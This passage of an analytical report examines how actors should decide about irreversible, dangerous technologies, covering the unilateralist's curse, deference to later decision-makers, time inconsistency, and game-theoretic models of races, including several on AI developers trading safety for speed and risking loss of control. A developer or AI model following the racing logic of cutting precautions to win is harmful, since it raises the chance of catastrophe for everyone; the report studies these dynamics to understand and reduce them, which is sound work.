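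People who can't talk to each other can adjust their own estimates instead, as bidders do to avoid the winner's curse. In an auction, the bidder with the highest estimate wins and so has probably paid too much. A sensible bidder therefore bids less than she thinks the item is worth. Similarly, an actor can set a threshold well above zero and go ahead only if her estimate of the action's value exceeds it. If true values are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors and about 1 for four. To choose her threshold, she needs at least a rough idea of how many others have the same choice.

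*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that fully rational actors would make this kind of adjustment without being told to. An actor's decision to go ahead makes a difference only if nobody else goes ahead. Suppose that four scientists are deciding whether to publish a paper that is equally likely to be good or harmful, and that each one's impression is right 75 percent of the time. If the other three would publish whenever their impressions were favourable, the fourth scientist's decision matters only when all three impressions were unfavourable. Even if her own impression is favourable, the paper then has only a 10 percent chance of being good, so she should not publish.

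But if all four reason like this, their silence is no evidence of their impressions, and each should trust her own again. The solution is for each scientist with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time, about 15 percent if there are fifteen scientists. The group then publishes a harmful paper 43 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent if everyone followed her own impression, and fails to publish a good one 18 percent of the time. This caution is much better than none, but the group is still wrong in about 30 percent of cases on average. In this example, a single scientist chosen at random would be wrong in only 25 percent of cases, and a majority vote of all fifteen in less than 2 percent.

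Real people often fail to make the adjustment. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes the winner's curse as robust in laboratory auctions, and cites a 1989 experiment in which managers of construction firms did no better than students. People improve with practice, and *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites a study of US federal auctions in which firms bid sensibly. But a first mover facing an irreversible step has had no practice, so she is more like the inexperienced bidders who do badly.

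The remaining remedy is to defer to the group, which Bostrom and colleagues summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor can keep her own opinion but let a law, a vote or a named person decide. They point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, since height is unrelated to optimism. In 1974, American biologists deferred to a group by pausing work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until a conference the next year could agree on safety guidelines.

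The table compares these remedies for five actors. The threshold of 1.14 comes from the same calculation as the figures for two and four.

| Rule for five actors | Takes a harmful step (V = −1) | Misses a good step (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may go ahead | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Anyone may go ahead if her estimate is above 1.14 | 7.8% | 5.3% |
| One named person decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
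| They average their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Anyone may block | 0.01% | 57.8% |

If one harmful step would be far worse than missing a good one, a group might reasonably choose the caution in the last row. That is different from one member choosing it for everybody.

Someone also has to decide who votes. Limiting the vote to those able to take the step leaves out everyone else the step would affect, as well as people who could have become able to take it but stopped because they thought it was wrong. A vote among laboratories able to make mirror bacteria might therefore exclude Adamala and Glass, and so favour going ahead. If no vote is possible, an actor can imagine one and follow the result she expects, but this helps only if she realises that her own view is unusual.

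### Whether the curse does more good than harm

Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own principle. Many advances came from people who defied almost everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, admits that the principle could be taken to mean that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the theory that the Earth moves round the Sun.

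Bostrom and colleagues offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. Humanity may also have been lucky, since its discoveries may amount to one large bet on science that happened to turn out well, rather than thousands of separate bets. Or people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues note that the last two replies lead to different advice. If humanity was lucky, people should adopt the principle now, but if the curse was offsetting too much deference, they should adopt it only where that deference has weakened. Bostrom and colleagues think it has weakened in science, which now rewards originality.

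*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues against a general principle of conformity because it would add to the pressure that loyalty, fear of punishment and the need for funding still put on people not to act alone. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) similarly suggests that people may already instinctively conform about the right amount, so trying to conform more would be excessive. Nobody has measured whether the people who run laboratories or governments conform about the right amount.

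The examples in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. But Tubman and Schindler had different goals from their opponents, whereas the curse concerns people who share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. A comment on the essay makes the same point about Galileo and Ellsberg. This difference weakens the essay's historical objection, but it also means the model fits biologists in one field better than hostile governments.

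The essay also claims that people already understand the dangers of sharing weapons technology, and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor there. Rotblat and the *Progressive*'s staff count against this, since both meant well. The magazine's staff thought secrecy about the hydrogen bomb was feeding the Cold War.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks institutions already deal with much of the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch dangerous drugs. Investors back ideas that most people think worthless, and society benefits from the few that work. Armstrong worries about the curse mainly where such protection is missing, as with very rare disasters, badly regulated industries and new technologies. Regulators in the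 1920s, for instance, were not equipped to stop leaded petrol. Irreversible steps often lack this protection too, because a later check can't undo them.

Anyone persuaded by the historical objection should be even more wary of blocks imposed by one party. Galileo acted alone, but the Church, which tried to stop him, had far more power to settle the matter for everyone. The 2013 version also warns that conformity could help powerful groups act together, including harmful ones such as a criminal cartel that any single boss could break up by leaving. A first mover who doubts her own judgment therefore has a reason to hold back, and usually a stronger reason not to impose a block until people who don't share her fears have examined the case for it.

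## Trust in those who will decide later

A first mover who doubts her own judgment has a reason to leave the choice to others. Whether she should depends on how well they would decide and how many of them there will be.

### One later decision-maker and ten

Suppose the first mover won't take the step herself, and can either leave the choice open or close it for good. The following model, which is this report's own, compares the two. The technology is good with probability g, and then brings a gain B. Otherwise it is bad and causes a loss L. The people who decide later permit a good technology with probability s and a bad one with probability f. Closing the choice is worth zero, so leaving it open is better if

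g × s × B > (1 − g) × f × L.

In other words, s/f has to be greater than (1 − g)L/(gB). The ratio s/f measures how well the later decision-makers tell good technologies from bad ones. Someone who decides by tossing a coin has a ratio of 1.

Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and permitting it brings a gain of 1 if it is good and a loss of 10 if it is bad. The first mover should then leave the choice open only if the chance that later decision-makers permit a good technology is more than 10 times the chance that they permit a bad one. For one later decision-maker who would permit a good technology 90 percent of the time and a bad one 2 percent of the time, this ratio is 45, so the first mover should leave the choice to him. If ten such people decide independently and any of them can permit the technology, they will almost certainly permit a good one, but the chance that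 they permit a bad one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3 percent. Their ratio is only about 5.5, so the first mover would do better to close off the choice.

| Later decision-makers | Permit a good technology | Permit a bad one | Ratio | Value of leaving the choice open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.0% | 45 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 99% | 4.0% | 25 | +0.30 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 9.6% | 10.4 | +0.02 |
| 6 | almost 100% | 11.4% | 8.8 | −0.07 |
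| 10 | almost 100% | 18.3% | 5.5 | −0.41 |
| 10, if two in a row must agree | almost 100% | 0.4% | 283 | +0.48 |

She can therefore trust each of the ten and still have good reason not to trust the series. As with the unilateralist's curse, the technology goes ahead if any one of them approves it. The first person already permits most good technologies, so the others add little benefit, but each adds nearly two percentage points of risk.

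The last row shows a rule between the two extremes, under which a technology goes ahead only if two consecutive decision-makers permit it. Sweden similarly requires parliament to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. In the example, a good technology waits a little over one extra turn on average, and the ratio is still about 26 with a hundred decision-makers.

The model assumes that people's errors are independent. If all ten made the same mistakes, their ratio would be 45, as it is for one person, and the true ratio is probably somewhere between the two results. The result is very sensitive to f. If each person would permit 1 percent of bad technologies instead of 2 percent, the ten would have a ratio of 10.5 and just pass, but no first mover could measure so small a difference. The ratio required also depends on how likely she thinks the technology is to be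 good. If she thought it 90 percent likely, the ratio would only have to be above 1.1. If the possible loss were a thousand times the gain, and good and bad were again equally likely, even the single decision-maker would fail.

An endless series can pass only if f falls fast enough, just as a block can prevent a step only if the hazard falls fast enough. If the first person has a 2 percent chance of permitting a bad technology, and each later person is a fifth less likely to permit it than the one before, the chance that anyone ever permits it is 9.6 percent, and the series narrowly passes.

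### What people could do and what they will do

The model uses the chance that later people will permit a bad technology, although every one of them could refuse it. Philosophers disagree about whether a decision made now should depend on what people would do later or on what they could do. Possibilists think a person should do her part in the best course of action open to her, even if she won't carry out the rest. Actualists think she should consider what would actually happen after each choice.

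The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith devised it in 1978, and Jackson and Pargetter used it to defend actualism in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks the professor for comments on a paper he will present at a job interview. If she agrees and writes the comments, he gets an excellent job. If she declines, he gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees and doesn't write them, he gets no job. She is able to write them, but if she agreed, she would put it off until it was too late.

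A possibilist says she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best thing she could do, while an actualist says she ought to decline, because the student would then end up with a job.

The main objection to possibilism is that it can require an act that will lead to the worst result. A friend who knew the professor well would surely tell her to decline. Possibilists reply that the best advice is sometimes false. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, but that doesn't mean he ought to turn left. Possibilists can also say that the professor ought to agree and write the comments, but that she ought to decline if she isn't going to write them.

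Actualism has the opposite problem. It seems to excuse the professor from a duty just because she is unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case, in which a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. An actualist has to say he should kill one today, even though he could kill nobody on either day.

Jackson and Pargetter try to avoid this by making the answer depend on the options being compared. If the professor compares only agreeing with declining, she ought to decline. If she compares whole courses of action, she ought to agree and write the comments. They accept the odd consequence that she ought to agree and write, yet ought not to agree.

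Much of this dispute disappears when other people will make the later choice. Michael Zimmerman, a leading possibilist, says that what matters is what a person can control. A first mover doesn't control a rival laboratory or the next government, so even a possibilist can treat their choices as facts about the world and decide based on what they will probably do.

The dispute arises again when the later decision-maker is the first mover herself, or an institution that she runs. Suppose a laboratory plans to develop a dangerous technology and withhold it until someone finds a defence. It could do that, but under commercial pressure it would release the technology early. A possibilist would tell it to develop the technology and keep to the plan, while an actualist would tell it not to start. If the harm is irreversible, the actualist's advice is much safer. But such reasoning can go wrong, as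 it does in the murderer's case. A government might justify a brutal block today by saying that it would otherwise do something worse next year, even though it could do neither.

*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) stresses that evaluating options and choosing which options to compare are separate problems. Even an actualist can reach the wrong conclusion by comparing the wrong options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man can go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and if he doesn't gamble, he will kill. If he compares only gambling with not gambling, it seems that he ought to gamble, although going to work would be better. A first mover facing ten later decision-makers would make the same mistake if she compared only leaving the choice completely open with closing it permanently. She would close it, although requiring two people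 in a row to agree is better than either.

The debate usually assumes there is a fact about what each person would do. *Probabilism* defends a third view, designed for cases where people's future free choices are still open. A first mover doesn't have to settle whether such facts exist, because the trust model requires only probabilities.

### Distrust of one's own later self

People often abandon a plan even though they have learned nothing new. Grenadier and Wang (2006), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, give the example of someone who prefers two apples in 101 days to one apple in 100 days, but prefers one apple today to two tomorrow. When day 100 arrives, this person will want the single apple. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

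Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will reliably follow it only if she discounts future benefits at a constant rate. At a constant rate, a day's delay reduces a benefit's value by the same proportion whether the delay comes tomorrow or next year. Strotz thought that most people are born especially impatient about the near future, and that parents and society teach them to plan more consistently.

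Someone who knows this about herself can precommit, by removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens, and Strotz had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on it if he had been paid sooner. Alternatively, she can choose the best plan among those she will actually follow, as an actualist would recommend.

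Strotz then asks why people don't precommit more often. He answers that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open. A first mover deciding whether to bind her own laboratory faces the same conflict, because in ten years the people there will know more about the technology but will also be closer to profiting from it.

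The problem can also arise between generations. Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, treats saving as a game in which each generation decides how much to leave to the next. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, explains why even conscientious generations might end up in this game. If everyone should count equally, the present generation should accept almost any sacrifice to make an investment that would bring a small benefit to each of an endless line of generations. Even in a more ordinary model of growth, people would have to save at least two thirds of their income. Arrow finds this unacceptable and concludes that a generation may give its own welfare extra weight, but the next generation may do the same.

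Suppose a dangerous step would benefit the generation that takes it by 10 and harm later generations by 15 in total. Each generation gives the welfare of all later ones half the weight of its own. The present generation values taking the step now at 10 − 7.5, or +2.5, so it wants to take it. It values its grandchildren taking the same step at 5 − 7.5, or −2.5, so it wants them to refuse. Every generation therefore wants to take the step itself but wants all later ones to refuse. If the present generation holds back, it can't assume that later generations will too, even if they have exactly the same values.

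Harstad (2015), in *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters*, gives several reasons to expect governments to be time-inconsistent. Politicians are impatient, like other people, and they answer to impatient voters. A group can also be inconsistent even when each member is consistent, if some are more patient than others. The patient members have most of the influence over plans for the distant future, because the impatient ones hardly care about it, but the impatient ones care a great deal about this year. In *Technology and Time Inconsistency* (Harstad, 2020), the fear of losing power has a similar effect. Grenadier and Wang suspect that firms with professional managers are more consistent than individual entrepreneurs, but they note that little research has examined which institutions have the problem, so a first mover has little evidence that her own organisation will resist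 temptation.

Distrust of later decision-makers can lead someone to act sooner. In Grenadier and Wang's model, an entrepreneur chooses when to make an irreversible investment. In standard models, he should typically wait until the payoff is at least double the cost. If he expects his later self to invest too early, waiting is worth less to him, so he accepts a lower return and invests sooner. An entrepreneur who wrongly believes that his later self will follow the plan waits longer, closer to the date that a consistent person would choose. The result reverses if the payoff arrives gradually, because an impatient person values the later income less and has less reason to invest. A first mover who expects her institution to misuse a choice might similarly decide to go ahead now, while she can still do it carefully.

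Harstad describes a gentler way to influence later decisions. A government that wants its successors to cut pollution can invest in clean technology, so that the cuts become cheaper and later politicians choose them willingly. It should give the largest subsidies to basic research, which affects the most later decisions, and tax investments that make pollution more attractive, such as oil drilling equipment. For mirror life, the equivalent might be funding better ways to make mirror-image drugs by ordinary chemistry, which would leave less reason to build a mirror cell. In the trust model, this would lower f without taking the choice away from anyone.

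### Leaving the choice to a wiser future

The best argument for leaving a choice open is that later people will probably know more. If they knew for certain whether the technology was good, they would permit it only if it was. In the example, leaving the choice open would then be worth 0.5, compared with zero for closing it and −4.5 for going ahead today. This is the option value of a delay, except that somebody else holds the option. The argument should appeal to a first mover who doubts her judgment, since she doesn't need to work out whether the technology is good.

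Some philosophers apply the same reasoning to moral questions. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe from catastrophe, takes its time to work out what kind of future would be best. People could act before settling everything, but should be confident of the general direction before doing anything irreversible. Slavery had respectable defenders for most of recorded history, so some of today's moral views are probably badly wrong too, and later people may be able to see which.

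But anyone able to take the step could end the reflection early, perhaps next year, after very little thought. Someone who wants to leave the decision to wiser people in the future may therefore have to support a block for now, provided those people can lift it.

The argument also assumes that knowledge will reach people who want to use it well. Suppose the later decision-maker will know the truth about the technology and will decide correctly unless he has been captured, meaning that he serves people who would profit from the step even if it harmed everyone else. A captured decision-maker permits everything, and better science would not make capture less likely. In the example, leaving the choice open is then better only if the chance of capture is below 10 percent. If ten people decide in turn, each with an independent chance of being captured, that chance has to be below about 1 percent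 for each person.

Capture can also work in the other direction, as when a company that sells an older product persuades officials to keep a good technology blocked. This lowers s and makes a permanent block more likely to survive for bad reasons.

A first mover can easily overestimate these dangers. Politicians on each side of an election usually think the other side would govern worse. If everyone in power blocked whatever they expected their successors to misuse, each government would restrict the next over ordinary disagreements. Specific evidence is more convincing, such as a regulator whose staff own shares in the companies they regulate, or a government that has abolished outside review. A first mover without such evidence may only have found that other people disagree with her.

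Someone deciding whether to block a technology may not need to decide how far to trust later decision-makers. If lifting the block requires two of them in a row to agree, wise decision-makers can still lift it after a short wait, and one who has been captured can't lift it alone. This protection fails if the same people capture both.

### The right to bind later decision-makers

Even a first mover who judges later people correctly may have no right to decide for them. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that one generation has no more right to bind another than one country has to bind its neighbour. He calculated from life expectancy tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that long. Madison replied that the living also inherit improvements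 that earlier people made, and can fairly inherit some obligations along with them. He also worried that a government whose laws kept expiring would be weak and would leave property insecure.

Strotz finds the same difficulty within a single life. If a man sets up an irrevocable trust and later wants his money back, it is unclear which of his two decisions other people should respect. Strotz compares him to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate, and each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. The brother in charge could tie up the estate for ever or spend heavily on his favourites while he can, but he has no special authority over the brothers who come after him. Ivanov (2023), in *Dynamic Inconsistency, Commitment, and Welfare in Strategic Settings*, also considers it ambiguous whether the choices a person acting alone commits to in advance are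 better than those she makes in the moment.

Strotz suggests trusting people's decisions about the future when those decisions don't cover any date that is near. He would let a person decide how much to save for the rest of his life, starting a couple of years from now, because immediate temptation hardly affects that decision. By the same reasoning, a rule on a dangerous technology deserves more respect if people agree on it before any of them can use the technology, and if it binds them as well as those who come later. The mirror-life warning meets both conditions, since the scientists issued it well before anyone could make the organism and gave up their own projects. A ban deserves much less respect if a leading company proposes it just after finishing its own system.

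Jefferson's objection to binding later generations also applies to going ahead with a technology. Once Austin's rabbits had spread, no later Australian could choose a continent without them. Later people can repeal most blocks, and as Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2015) point out, future policies can undo the effects of present ones. So anyone who shares Jefferson's objection should object more strongly to an irreversible step than to an ordinary law against it. The objection is strongest against a block that nobody could lift, such as one enforced by a surveillance system that its subjects could never vote to end.

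Even a block that can be repealed takes a choice away from people who never agreed to it. If the technology would have cured a disease, some patients will die before anyone repeals the block. But the people whom a bad technology would harm haven't agreed to it either, and many of them may not have been born yet. Whoever decides first can't get consent from either group, but she can at least leave later people her evidence as well as the power to repeal the block, so that they don't have to take her refusal on trust.

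## Races and pre-emption

Pre-emption means acting early because one expects to lose by being second. It can lead two parties to take a step long before either wants to, because each expects the other to take it.

### Adopting a technology too early

The standard account comes from economics, where the technology is harmless and only money is at stake. Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985) models two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. In the version set out in full in Steg's *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time* (2016), the cost of adopting falls over time, and the first firm to adopt earns extra profit until the other follows.

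Suppose each of two firms earns $2 million a year with its old machines. If only one firm has the new machines, it earns $10 million a year and the other earns $1 million. If both have them, each earns $5 million. Installing the machines costs $200 million today, the cost falls at a rate of 10 percent a year, and both firms discount future money at 5 percent a year. A firm with a guaranteed right to go first would wait about 13 years, and its future profits would be worth $58.6 million today.

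Without that guarantee, the other firm would do better to adopt just before year 13. The first firm can foresee this and adopt earlier still. The adoption date stops getting earlier at year 6.8, when installation is so expensive that going first is no better than going second. One firm adopts then, the other waits until year 20, and each gets $45.2 million. If they had both waited and adopted together in year 23, each would have got $52.6 million.

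An agreement to wait until year 23 wouldn't hold, because either firm could break it in year 13 and get $58.6 million. But Fudenberg and Tirole show that both firms may still wait if the gain from pre-emption is small enough. If being the only firm with the machines brought in $6.5 million a year instead of $10 million, a firm could get at most $52.3 million by adopting early, slightly less than by waiting. Waiting together would then be stable, but so would a race in which one firm adopts after about 14 years and each gets $49.7 million. The outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Steg finds further cases in which the firms plan to adopt together at a late date, but each thinks there is a small chance at every moment that the other will adopt early, which is enough to make adopting early as good as waiting.

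### Trading care for speed

A race to adopt new machines wastes money, but in a race to build something dangerous, competitors may save time by taking fewer precautions. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

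In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. They call e enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But with n teams, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case lowering s adds x to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With five teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

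Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, the chance of disaster is:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 18.8% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

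Greater enmity between teams always increases the danger. Adding teams usually does too, except when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than the speed gained by carelessness. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

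In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own. A leading team that knows a competitor is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether it needs to. But the risk can be higher when each team knows only its own ability than when it knows its competitors' as well. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams have a 77.8 percent chance of disaster in the first case and a 66.7 percent chance in the second.

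These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows μ or e for a real race. In the model, each team also chooses its precautions only once, so a team can't slow down when it sees another slow down, and no team can decide to stop.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether rivals could agree to stop depends on what each would do if it were sure the other had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. In a stag hunt, each prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to go ahead if the other goes ahead. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

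Grace shows how one race can turn into the other. Two players can each build a weapon at a cost of 1, and if only one builds, it takes 10 from the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace then adds a 50 percent chance that, if anyone builds, everything is destroyed and each player loses 10. If the other player doesn't build, a player gets −1 on average by building and 0 by not building. If the other player builds, a player gets −6 on average by building and −10 by not building. Each player should therefore do whatever the other does.

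The same payoffs give a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of destruction is below 45 percent and a stag hunt when it is between 45 and 90 percent. Above 90 percent, a player should not build even if the other does. Grace stresses that the payoffs are invented, and that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building an AI. A greater loss from destruction would lower the 45 percent threshold but leave the 90 percent threshold unchanged, because once one player builds, the other faces the same risk whether he builds or not.

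Recent writers on AI disagree about which game-theoretic model fits the competition between states. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, a state that pauses while its rival continues becomes less secure. That result is nearly inevitable because the formula has no term for a catastrophe that would hit both states. The paper puts relative power first on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one.

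In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a common reason for wanting to race. They argue that, on the same assumption, a race is extremely dangerous because it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. They therefore see a trust dilemma, in which cooperation is the better choice for states that want to survive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a state should expect less from racing even if its opponents don't race, because advancing fast enough to get far ahead would also make its AI harder to control.

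RAND has published work pointing both ways on whether rivals in a race would cooperate. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) presents the race in its title as one where each side has an incentive not to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

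The disagreement is therefore largely about how bad a shared catastrophe would be compared with losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad it would have to be for pausing to be the better choice. In the paper's model, two states each choose to pause or to race towards superintelligence, and a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C. If the states are equally capable and technological uncertainty is moderate, racing against a state that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50 to 68 percent.

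By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, both states race if C is below 0.76. Between 0.76 and 2.16 they are in a stag hunt, where each does better to pause only if the other pauses. Above 2.16, each pauses even if the other races. So a catastrophe doesn't have to be infinitely bad for a pause to serve a state's own interest. Roussel and colleagues present a C above 1 as a departure from the 2013 model, but that model can already represent a disaster much worse than losing by setting enmity low. The more important change is that states must either pause or race, and can't make small cuts in safety as they could in the 2013 model.

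An unequal race can end differently from an equal one. If one state has a 73 percent chance of winning when both make the same choice, and C is 1, the leader prefers to pause whatever the other does, while the state behind prefers to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that people behave this way. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development under different levels of maximum risk. Their unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition, but not with the maximum risk or their attitudes to risk. However, an unsafe choice endangered only the participant who made it, so the result may not hold where everyone would suffer.

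Roussel and colleagues' paper is a preprint that has not yet gone through peer review. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The 15 percent figure is a judgment based on surveys of researchers. The formulas are useful mainly because readers can replace that figure with their own.

### What rivals know about each other

In the 2013 model, knowledge of rivals makes a race more dangerous. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms keep improving a technology, and each improvement raises the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. A firm can stop for good at any time and still earn money from what it has built.

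If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too, so neither needs to go on for fear of the other.

If news that a firm has stopped takes time to reach its rival, the firm loses ground and remains exposed to the danger until the rival notices. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the news takes more than 15 periods on average, it is stable for both firms to race for ever. Racing for ever makes disaster certain, but outcomes in which the firms stop are also possible.

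Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be irrational and never stop. In the same example, if news takes two periods on average to arrive, rational firms always race when each thinks the other is less than about 9 percent likely to be rational. Between 9 and 17 percent, either racing or stopping together is stable, and above 17 percent two rational firms are unlikely to race for ever. These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth 8.5 times as much as racing in the example, and they would be higher for a less dangerous technology.

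Faster news about a rival can also keep firms from stopping together. If each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational, they can stop together when news takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive. They can't when it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, because each is tempted to keep going until it sees that the other has stopped. Stopping works again below 0.6 periods, because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost at once.

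Much of the disagreement with the 2013 model arises because the two papers consider different information. Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with how able a rival is, and Fudenberg and Koh with whether it has stopped. A first mover would like her rivals to know that she has stopped without learning how close they are to catching up, but an inspection could easily reveal both. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy about ability can make trust harder to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing itself will encourage secrecy and make cooperation on safety research harder, so rivals may be unable to observe each other's conduct when they most need to.

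When Roussel and colleagues halve the uncertainty about the technology in their example of two equal states, the cost of catastrophe at which a stag hunt begins rises from 0.76 to 1.59, and the cost at which a state would pause alone rises from 2.16 to 8.86. Both rise because states that are confident about what it takes to win gain more from a burst of speed. Roussel and colleagues also suspect that a pause would be easier if states were unsure who was ahead, as in the 2013 model, but their own model doesn't include this.

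### How much confidence restraint requires

A first mover in a stag hunt should hold back if she is confident enough that her rival will. The philosopher Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gives an example we can use to calculate how confident she needs to be. If she builds superintelligence first, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction, and otherwise she shapes the world that follows. If her rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival shapes the world. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 percent, and otherwise the outcome is somewhere between what each wants.

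Carlsmith doesn't say what happens if both rush, or how much worse a rival's world would be, so the calculation needs some assumptions. Let extinction be worth 0, a world shaped by the first mover 1, and a world shaped by her rival v. If neither rushes, the surviving world is worth the average of 1 and v. If only one side rushes, it finishes first; if both do, each has an even chance of finishing first. Each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and the rival sees the race the same way with the roles reversed.

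If both hold back, the first mover expects 0.9 × (1 + v)/2, or 0.45 + 0.45v. Rushing alone gives her 0.5. If both rush, she expects half of 0.5 plus half of 0.4v, or 0.25 + 0.2v, and if only her rival rushes, she expects 0.4v. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, she should hold back too when

p × (0.45v − 0.05) > (1 − p) × (0.25 − 0.2v).

The left side is what she gains by joining in restraint, and the right side is what she loses by holding back alone, each weighted by its probability. Solving for p gives

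p > (0.25 − 0.2v)/(0.2 + 0.25v).

| Value of a rival's world (v) | Neither rushes | Only she rushes | Both rush | Only the rival rushes | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | None is enough |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 46% |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 23% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 11% |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if v is below one ninth, because a participant would then rush even if she were certain that her rival wouldn't. Above one ninth, it is a stag hunt. A participant who thinks a world shaped by her rival would be half as good as one she shaped herself should hold back if she thinks the rival is at least 46 percent likely to do the same, even though holding back alone would give her the worst result.

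The rival makes the same calculation about her. If she needs to be only 23 percent confident that he will hold back, but he needs to be 84 percent confident that she will, the outcome depends mostly on whether she can convince him. Carlsmith warns that these predictions can be self-fulfilling. A government that announces its opponent will obviously race gives the opponent a reason to do so.

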